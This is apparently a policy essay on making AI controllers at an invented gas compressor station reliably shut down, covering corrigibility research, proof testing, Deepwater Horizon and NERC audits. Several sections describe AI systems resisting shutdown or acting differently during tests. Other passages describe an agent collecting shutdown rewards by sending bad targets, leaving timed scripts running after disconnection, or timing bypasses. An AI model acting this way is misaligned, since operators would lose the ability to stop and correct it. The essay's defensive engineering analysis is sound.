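The rule against causing a shutdown exists because designers could overcorrect. If the owner rewarded the station's agent too much for being disconnected, the agent could collect the reward by sending bad targets until the dispatcher turned the selector.

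One idea is to make the reward for shutting down equal to what the agent would have expected from carrying on, so that it is indifferent between the two. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows how a simple version fails. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 5 from carrying on where someone can press the shutdown button, and 8 from taking a route where nobody can. A reward of 5 for shutting down makes it indifferent in the first case, but it will still choose the route where nobody can press the button.

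According to *Human Control* (2023), indifference works only if the person stays vigilant and can still shut down the agent and anything it has created, and if the agent loses nothing by being cautious. An indifferent agent also has no reason to prepare for a shutdown. At the station, it might write a script that sends targets on a timer, and the script could keep running after the dispatcher disconnected the agent. It would also make no effort to keep the compressor in a condition the fallback can handle.

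*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports that the designs in the 2015 paper failed the condition about new agents, and that Soares and colleagues considered the problem largely unsolved. *Corrigibility Transformation* offers a method that applies to any goal and meets the other four conditions, with an extension for new agents. Such methods change what an agent maximises, which is a decision for its developer. An owner who uses a commercial model can't make that change, and would struggle to verify that the developer had made it.

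### How likely is resistance?

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy six assumptions will reliably prevent a shutdown whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) disputes how much follows from this. One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it interfered with the shutdown button. The theorem also concerns an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent with some respect for people's wishes would also give weight to the request itself. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

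Thorstad's objection has force against its target, the claim that AI could resist shutdown while causing an existential catastrophe. Shutdown at a plant must meet a much stricter standard. The SIS at the compressor station may fail no more than once in 500 demands, while a dog that drops things when told to 95 per cent of the time fails once in 20.

Thorstad also warns that some remedies reduce performance too much. One recent method trains agents to have no preference about how long they run, so they forgo whatever they could have gained by running longer. This could be a serious loss for an agent with a long project, but it matters less at a station whose fallback performs nearly as well as the learned controller.

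In tests, some leading language models have sometimes acted to avoid being shut down, although clearer instructions greatly reduce this. Thorstad notes that all sides accept that the evidence is limited. The findings are relevant to a plant that uses an agent built on such a model, especially if the agent can run software or send messages. They provide almost no evidence about a small neural network whose only outputs are a speed and a valve opening. The experiments with overrides are better evidence for that controller, though they took place in simple grid worlds a few squares wide.

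### When failures coincide with demands

Resistance matters for compliance because the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is an average over time. The average is correct only if demands for shutdown are no more likely when the shutdown would fail than when it would work.

Suppose technicians bypass the station's SIS for 1 per cent of the year, or about 88 hours, and that it otherwise fails once in 1,000 demands. If demands are spread evenly, the PFD is about 0.011. If 30 per cent of them fall within those 88 hours, it is:

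0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.001 ≈ 0.3

The shutdown now fails on at least 30 per cent of demands, although the equipment and the hours of bypass are the same. With one dangerous target every two years and a relief valve that copes with nine out of ten, the pipe would burst about once in 67 years. If the bypass hours were spread evenly, it would burst about once in 1,800 years. The owner's limit was one burst in 10,000 years.

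Demands can cluster in this way without a hostile AI. Technicians often bypass protection during maintenance, when equipment is stopping and starting and the process is less steady than usual. A controller that is still learning may learn that high pressures bring no penalty while the SIS is bypassed, and move towards them. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), a controller trained behind a filter that corrects its unsafe commands may also come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it. This dependence does no harm while the filter is working, but it makes a bypass more dangerous than the owner's records would suggest. A general agent might even be able to anticipate a bypass by reading the maintenance calendar.

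A good rule is to disconnect the learned controller before anyone bypasses the shutdown that protects against it, and to keep it disconnected until the bypass ends, so that its targets cannot cause a demand during that time. Hiding the bypass from the controller instead would be unreliable, because it could infer the bypass from other signs, such as a valve that has stopped responding. The owner should also record, for every demand, whether any part of the shutdown was out of service at the time. If this was true of far more than 1 per cent of demands, the calculated PFD is wrong, whatever the reason.

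### Two ways to write the duty

A law could require evidence that the controller does not resist, or it could require a shutdown that works whatever the controller does.

Evidence about the controller is useful because an owner who knows that a training method ignores overrides can expect fewer unpleasant surprises. Practising handovers during training also takes little effort. But the mathematical guarantees depend on conditions that no working plant meets, and retraining can make old evidence useless. A controller can also learn to pass a test, as the evolutionary program did. For a hosted model, a developer with a commercial interest in the result would hold most of the evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act does not solve these problems, because it treats interference with a shutdown instruction as an incident to handle afterwards.

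A shutdown that doesn't depend on the learned controller's behaviour avoids most of these difficulties. If a relay interrupts the permission signal to the PLC, the learned controller's targets have no effect, whether the problem comes from a bad script, a habit from training or a plan to avoid shutdown. An inspector can check the shutdown circuit by tracing its wires, without understanding the model.

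*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a learned controller can reach the best performance its safety limits allow if it trains and runs with the same safety filter. The proof assumes that the filter never lets the system leave its safe states, which a simple pressure limit cannot guarantee. Still, the result weakens the usual objection that hard limits make a learned controller perform worse, and that owners must therefore choose between a strict shutdown and a useful AI.

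The law should therefore require the independent shutdown and treat evidence about the controller as a supplement. An owner shouldn't be able to claim a better PFD because a vendor has certified that its model won't resist shutdown.

### When the AI has other jobs

The independent shutdown works no matter what the controller does through the connection that the relay cuts, but an AI may influence the plant in other ways. For example, the owner might also use the hired agent as a control room assistant, a maintenance planner and a programmer.

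| The AI's other job | How the shutdown could fail with a perfect relay | What the law could require |
|---|---|---|
| Advising operators | The agent reports that a pressure reading is probably a faulty sensor, so the dispatcher waits | Automatic limits that no advice can delay, and readings that reach the dispatcher without passing through the AI |
| Scheduling maintenance | The agent postpones a valve test, or places a bypass on the evening when a demand is most likely | A person who doesn't rely on the AI approves tests and bypasses |
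| Writing control code | The PLC program accepts targets by a second route, or the fallback contains an error | The relay cuts every route from the AI, and independent reviewers check the PLC and fallback programs |

Each of these failures could be unintentional. An assistant that is wrong about a sensor does the same damage whether or not it has a goal, so the law doesn't need to require proof of motive.

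Advice is the hardest of the three to control. The station dispatcher is responsible for noticing problems that no fixed limit covers, and a persuasive wrong answer from the assistant can remove that protection. A strict rule would let the assistant recommend a disconnection but never advise against one. The dispatcher would lose some useful reassurance, and there would be more needless handovers.

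The maintenance example shows why a limit on total bypass hours is not enough. The planner could raise the failure rate from about 1 per cent to 30 per cent by rescheduling the bypass hours, without changing their total of 88. Whoever approves a bypass should check the forecast demand for that period and confirm that the learned controller is disconnected.

When an AI writes the control code, a physical relay is much safer than a software selector, because an error in the PLC program can't reconnect a wire. But the PLC also runs the fallback, and a relay can't protect the station if the same AI wrote the fallback badly. If reviewers can't check the fallback without the AI's help, they should write a simpler one. A table of speeds that two engineers can read in an afternoon would be enough.

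## How can the shutdown be tested and audited?

A shutdown's calculated reliability holds only if tests find its hidden faults. The owner of the compressor station has to run those tests, and someone else must be able to check the results. Process plants and power grids have established rules for this.

### From a written requirement to a working trip

IEC 61511 covers a safety function from its first specification to its removal. At the compressor station, one such function is the pressure trip, which closes the shutoff valves when the outlet pressure passes 73 bar. It would go through six steps:

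1. **Requirements.** Engineers write down the hazard, the safe state, the trip limit of 73 bar, the 14 seconds available, the highest acceptable PFD (0.002) and the time between tests.
2. **Factory test.** Before delivery, the supplier feeds artificial pressure readings into the logic unit and checks its commands. Faults are cheap to correct at this point, but the station's own sensors and valves are not yet connected.
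3. **Site test.** After installation, engineers test the whole function with the real sensors, wiring and valves, and compare the results with the written requirements.
4. **Independent assessment.** A team that includes at least one experienced person from outside the design team reviews the work before gas enters the station.
5. **Operation.** Technicians carry out proof tests and log every bypass. Engineers compare the actual number of demands and failures with the number they assumed in the design.
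6. **Change.** Before anyone alters the function, engineers work out what the change could affect and return to the earliest step that it touches.

The last two steps can go on for decades. Process Online's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* notes that the process, the raw materials and the staff will all change in that time. It adds that the standard's original clauses on operation and change explained their intent but not how owners should achieve it.

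For each bypass, the log should record who approved it, when it began and ended, and what protected the station in the meantime. If a technician forgets to remove a bypass, the station may have no pressure trip until the next full test.

An auditor can follow only a few functions through all six steps. HSE's *Discipline guidance* suggests that the owner of a UK site show how it maintains its safety systems by describing one representative function linked to a major accident. The owner must also give the proof-test frequency, explain how it arrived at that figure, and justify any departure from the IEC standards.

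### What a proof test must exercise

According to *Proof Testing* (Green, 2016), a proof test should expose hidden dangerous failures in every component of the function. For the pressure trip, a technician would have to apply real pressure to the sensor and confirm that the valves close. Owners often test the parts separately, which lets them choose a different interval for each, but every partial test leaves some of the function unchecked.

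| Test of the pressure trip | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Send an artificial signal to the logic unit | A blocked or badly calibrated sensor |
| Apply pressure to the sensor but keep the valves open | A seized valve |
| Move a valve through a tenth of its travel | A valve that closes too slowly or doesn't seal |
| Trip both channels together | One dead channel, because the other closes the valves |
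| Trip each channel separately, with little gas flowing | A valve that can't close against full flow |

A test can also use the wrong method. At BP's Texas City refinery, technicians checked a high-level alarm every six months by pushing its float up with a metal rod. In March 2005 a unit overfilled, the alarm did not sound, and an explosion killed 15 people. Investigators later found a defect in the float that had probably kept the alarm from working. Pushing the float up concealed the defect. The manufacturer recommended raising the liquid level instead, which would have tested the float itself.

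Some faults can't be found by any test. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives the example of canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, which a test would destroy. Other components can't be tested while the process runs, or can be tested only by exposing workers to danger. HSE has found that owners' tests sometimes miss faults that their PFD calculations assume the tests will find. An owner should therefore list the faults that each test can't detect and include them in the calculation.

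Technicians should also record how the equipment behaved before they cleaned or adjusted it. If they grease a sticking valve and then time it, the record will show a normal time, and the owner won't learn that the valve had been slow for months.

### Deepwater Horizon's emergency controls

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and exploded, killing 11 people. The last physical barrier was the blowout preventer, a stack of seals and cutting blades on the seabed. Its dead-man system was designed to close a pair of blades to cut the drill pipe and seal the well if the preventer lost electrical power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig. Two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could each trigger the system.

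The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) describes faults in both pods. Bad wiring in the blue pod had drained a battery, so that pod could not act. In the yellow pod, a valve's two coils were miswired and worked against each other, so the valve would have stayed shut if both had received power. But another battery had probably failed, so one coil could open the valve alone.

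The Board therefore thinks the dead-man system most likely worked that day, because one fault cancelled out another. Earlier investigations had reached different conclusions. The well still stayed open, because the drill pipe had buckled off-centre and the blades cut only part of it.

Transocean, which owned the rig, and BP tested the blowout preventer every week. Those tests did not cover the emergency controls, which closed the blades through a separate high-pressure function. No US rule required testing that function or the dead-man system. A 2003 study for the regulator had warned that a fault in such a system would go unnoticed until the system was needed and failed to work.

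US rules now require a test of the dead-man system, but the Board argues that a preventer with the same faults could still pass. If the crew cuts power and hydraulic pressure and the blades close, they know only that at least one control unit works. The manufacturer's factory test is better because it checks each of the four electronic modules separately. The tester cuts one supply, waits 30 seconds to confirm that nothing happens, then cuts the other and checks that the system acts within 15 seconds, before repeating the test in the opposite order. According to the Board, the faulty wiring could not have passed this factory test.

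Even the tests after the accident were misleading. The yellow pod completed its emergency sequence in all three tests, though with a delay in the first. According to the Board, the weak battery died during that first test, which allowed the miswired valve to open. Investigators had also misunderstood their test equipment, which powered both coils when they meant to power one, and only one when they meant to power both. A tester should therefore check the test equipment first, and should treat an unexplained delay as a failure even if the device eventually works.

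The compressor station could have the same problem. It meets its PFD target only if both pressure channels work, and a test that trips them together could keep passing for years after one has failed.

A test also has to resemble the real emergency. Until the day of the accident, the drilling used pipe of a size that the blades could not reliably have cut. Even a perfect test of the wiring would not have revealed that.

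The UK, Norway and Australia require offshore companies to have an independent party verify their critical safety equipment. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board supports such verification but warns that it could become useless if the regulator takes no part, because one company would be paying another to approve its work.

### How grid companies prove they did the maintenance

A large utility may own thousands of relays that act only when something goes wrong on the grid. NERC's *Reliability Standard PRC-005-6* sets the longest permitted time between checks for each part of a protection system. These are some of its intervals:

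| Part | What the owner must check | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Communications link with no monitoring | That it works | 4 months |
| Lead-acid station battery (vented type) | Supply voltage and fluid level | 4 months |
| The same battery | Charger, connections and condition of the cells | 18 months |
| Relay with no monitoring | Settings, and calibration or inputs and outputs | 6 years |
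| Relay that monitors itself and raises alarms | Settings, inputs and outputs | 12 years |
| Trip coil, which releases the breaker | That it can operate the breaker | 6 years |
| Trip circuit with no monitoring | Every path from the relay through the trip coil | 12 years |

Each test interval starts on the first day of the year or month after the last test, so an owner who tests a relay in January 2026 has until the end of 2032 to test it again. Equipment that reports its own faults needs less frequent periodic testing or none. The trip coil is an exception and needs a test every six years, however well the owner monitors its circuit.

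Owners with at least 60 similar components may instead base the interval on their own failure records, provided that no more than 4 per cent of the components have problems. This count excludes software errors, design errors and wrong settings. Those exclusions may be reasonable for relays, but they would leave out most of what can go wrong with a learned controller.

The federal gas rule in eCFR's *Compressor stations* requires owners to inspect and test each remote control shutdown device at least once every calendar year, with no more than 15 months between tests. A real station like the invented one would probably have to test its remote trip under this rule. The rule doesn't specify which components the test must include, and a selector that disconnects an AI without stopping the compressor might not count as a shutdown device.

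NERC and its six regional organisations enforce PRC-005 through audits, spot checks, investigations and companies' own reports. The owner must produce evidence such as dated work orders and inspection records. *PRC-005-6 maintenance tables*, a spreadsheet from the regional organisation ReliabilityFirst, lets a company note where its records document each required check. If an owner on fixed maintenance intervals has missed the required maintenance on more than 15 per cent of one type of component, the violation is in the most severe of four grades.

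Companies' own controls identified nearly 80 per cent of the 863 possible violations of all standards reported to regulators in the first half of 2025, according to NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program Mid-Year* (2025). NERC takes a high share of self-reports as a sign that those controls work, but it may also mean that auditors see too little to find much on their own. RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026) reports that PRC-005 accounted for 89 violations in 2025, the most of any operations and planning standard.

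The maximum penalty under the Federal Power Act is $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to a January 2025 Federal Register notice, but actual penalties are usually far smaller. RTO Insider's *PRC-005-6*, a news page about the standard, lists settlements of $30,000, $90,000 and $141,000, some of which may cover other standards too. Alberta MSA's *Notice of Specified Penalty* (2026) records a $15,000 fine under Alberta's version of the standard, which might be less than the missed maintenance would have cost, for a three-year breach that the company had not reported.

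### What an attestation leaves out

Records can omit equipment that needs testing. NERC (2019) published a case in which a company hadn't scheduled tests for 108 older relays because they had never been in its maintenance database. The company found them by comparing the database with diagrams of its substations.

Before that comparison, an officer of the company could have honestly signed a statement that it had done all its scheduled tests. A yearly attestation like the one in Virginia's HB 1521 has this weakness because it records only what the officer believes. It does give the officer a reason to ask questions before signing, and a false statement is easier to punish than a vague policy. But an auditor learns more from dated test records, and still more from walking through the station to check that the equipment list is complete. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for verification only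 after the government has ordered a shutdown, which is too late to find a channel that doesn't work.

### How many trials are enough?

Because a newly trained controller has no failure records, the owner may want to establish by trial how often a handover from it fails.

If a handover fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the PFD is below *p*, the owner needs enough successes to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

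number of trials = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

| PFD to demonstrate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Time at one failure-free trial a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 30 | About 50 | 7 months |
| 0.01 | About 300 | About 470 | 6 years |
| 0.002 (the station's target for its SIS) | About 1,500 | About 2,400 | 29 years |
| 0.001 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 | 57 years |

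An 18-month trial, like the staging period in California's original SB 1011, would allow 78 weekly handovers. If they all succeeded, they would show only that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below about 0.04.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real demands. A dispatcher who turns the selector 300 times on one mild afternoon learns mainly that the relay works under those conditions. The trials should cover different seasons, flows and states of wear, and the faults that could require a handover.

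At one test a year, it would take 300 years to demonstrate a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01. Yearly proof tests can therefore find faults, but the PFD has to be calculated. That calculation requires parts with known failure rates, which is another reason to use a relay that works the same way whichever model is connected. The trials can then focus on whether the fallback can recover the station from the state in which the AI leaves it.

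### What a simulator can show

A simulator can run 3,000 handovers overnight without using any gas. But the results apply to the real station only if the simulator is right about it:

real failure rate ≤ failure rate in the simulator + share of cases in which the simulator wrongly predicts success

Suppose 10,000 simulated handovers all succeed, so the failure rate in the simulator is below about 0.0003. Suppose the engineers also reproduce 100 real handovers in the simulator, and it predicts the right outcome every time. By the rule used above, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 3 per cent of cases, so the evidence shows only that the real PFD is below about 0.03. Another million simulated handovers would hardly change that. To support a PFD of 0.002, the owner would need to compare the simulator with about 1,500 real handovers, as many as it would need without a simulator.

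Engineers can learn more from each comparison by looking at the peak pressure as well as the outcome. Suppose that the simulator has always predicted the peak pressure to within 0.1 bar, and that the highest simulated peak is 0.5 bar below the trip limit. The simulator's error would then have to be five times its largest known error before a predicted success became a trip. This margin is a good reason to trust the predicted successes, but only under conditions like those in the comparisons.

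The simulator may also leave out faults that occur in the real plant. If it assumes that the recycle valve closes properly, it can't show how the fallback performs when the valve leaks. If the developer trained the controller in the same simulator, the controller may have learned targets that work only because of the simulator's errors, and more tests in that simulator won't reveal those errors.

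Simulation is still the best way to look for failures in conditions too dangerous to create on purpose. Engineers can investigate any failure that occurs in the simulator, but a long run of successes is much weaker evidence of how the shutdown would work at the real station.

### Does retraining void the tests?

Under IEC 61511, engineers must assess a change to a safety system before they make it, and repeat any work the change affects. The learned controller is outside the safety system, but retraining it can change how often the station needs protection and how quickly the pressure can rise. An owner should therefore treat retraining as a modification, though that would not void all of the earlier evidence.

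| Earlier evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Proof tests of the SIS | Valid, if the AI can't write to any part of it |
| Tests showing that the relay cuts off the AI's targets | Valid, if the AI has gained no new route to the equipment |
| Handovers from the worst targets that the PLC accepts | Valid, if the PLC's limits are the same |
| Handovers from the old model's usual targets | Void |
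| Record of how often the AI caused a demand | Void |

Testing from the worst permitted targets is harder, but the results remain valid for every later version of the model. Technicians can disconnect the AI at a quiet time, enter those targets by hand and check that the fallback keeps the pressure below 73 bar.

The record of demands is harder to replace. The station's calculation assumes that the controller sends a dangerous target once every two years. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the owner would need about six years without one. If the owner retrains the model every six months, six months without a demand shows only that the version causes fewer than about six a year. The owner can retrain less often, narrow the PLC's limits, or design the protection for more frequent demands. A controller that keeps learning while it operates never builds up a record, so the safety calculation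 should not depend on its behaviour.

The developer of a hosted model might change the software without telling the owner. The contract should therefore name a fixed version and require notice of any change. If an agent takes instructions in plain English, a new instruction or software tool can alter its behaviour as much as retraining can, so the owner should record and assess those changes too.

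### Who should know about a test?

Technicians can announce a test of a valve or relay because the equipment works the same way whether or not anyone expects the test, and an unannounced test would only add danger.

People behave differently when they expect a test. If the dispatcher knows that an alarm will sound at ten o'clock, a drill won't measure how long the dispatcher takes to notice it. A supervisor should know the time and be able to cancel the drill, and the neighbouring control rooms should know that one will take place that week.

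A learned controller could also behave differently during a test than at other times. A general agent with access to staff email or the maintenance calendar could find out when a test is due and act more cautiously that day, so the test schedule should stay out of every system the agent can read. A small neural network can't read a calendar, but if every test takes place on a mild morning with little gas flowing, the results won't show what it does on a cold evening. Choosing the dates at random, within safe limits, deals with both problems.

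NERC's regional organisations notify companies of an audit about 270 days ahead and again 90 days ahead. This gives companies time to organise their records, though an honest company can't use it to produce a dated record of a test that never took place. For a live demonstration, the auditor should agree on a week with the owner and choose the exact time on the day.

### What does a live test cost?

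A full test of the pressure trip stops the station. In the earlier example, the pipe downstream holds enough gas for three hours without the station, so a 90-minute test uses half the reserve. On the cold evening when the reserve lasts only an hour, the same test would cut off customers. The owner should test the whole trip once a year in mild weather, preferably when the station has to stop for maintenance anyway. Technicians can test the sensors and logic more often, one channel at a time, while the other stays in service.

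Testing also wears equipment. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board accepts that frequent use of the high-pressure function might have worn out the Deepwater Horizon's blades. A real trip can replace a scheduled test if the station's recorder shows when each sensor, logic unit and valve responded.

A handover to the fallback controller is much cheaper to test, because the gas keeps flowing. If the fallback burns $100 more fuel an hour, the ten 12-hour practice shifts a year suggested earlier would cost $12,000. The owner of one compressor station therefore has little reason to test disconnecting its AI only on paper. The 300 battery sites would have to take turns, with the grid operator's agreement.

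### The auditor's file

An auditor of the compressor station should be able to demand the 14 items below. The limits are those of the invented station.

| Item | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| List of the AI's connections and of all shutdown equipment | The auditor traces a sample of cables and network links and finds nothing missing from the list |
| Written requirements | Each hazard the AI could cause has a safe state, trigger, time limit and maximum PFD |
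| PFD calculation | The result is 0.002 or less, using actual test dates, bypass hours and faults that the tests can't find |
| Factory and site tests | Each channel tripped the station without help from the other |
| Independent assessment | Somebody from outside the design team signed it before the AI gained control authority, and no serious finding is still open |
| Latest proof test | It is at most 15 months old and ran from real pressure at the sensor to closed valves, which shut within 14 seconds of the pressure passing 73 bar |
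| Condition before repair | Each test record shows how the equipment behaved before anyone adjusted it, with an explanation for any slowing |
| Handover tests | From the worst targets that the PLC accepts, the fallback kept the pressure below 73 bar, and the AI stayed disconnected until a person restored it |
| Bypass log | Every entry has an approver, a start and an end, and the AI was disconnected throughout |
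| Log of trips, handovers and manual shutdowns | Demands are no more frequent than the calculation assumes, and somebody checked after each manual shutdown whether the automatic one would have worked |
| Model record | The model in use matches the approved version, and each change has an assessment and a list of repeated tests |
| Simulator results | The owner claims no lower failure rate than the comparisons with real handovers support |
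| Staff records | Every dispatcher has run the station on its fallback in the past year and passed a timed drill |
| Live demonstration | At a moment the auditor chooses, the dispatcher disconnects the AI and the station keeps running |

The auditor can check most of these from records in a day or two. Tracing the connections takes longer and requires someone who understands control systems, but without it the auditor might miss a second route from the AI to the recycle valve.

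If the station fails on an item that affects the shutdown, it should run on its fallback until the owner corrects the fault. The owner then pays for extra fuel but customers keep their gas, so the auditor can insist on the correction. If the fallback itself fails its test, the owner may have to limit how much gas the station handles or staff it around the clock until the fallback works.
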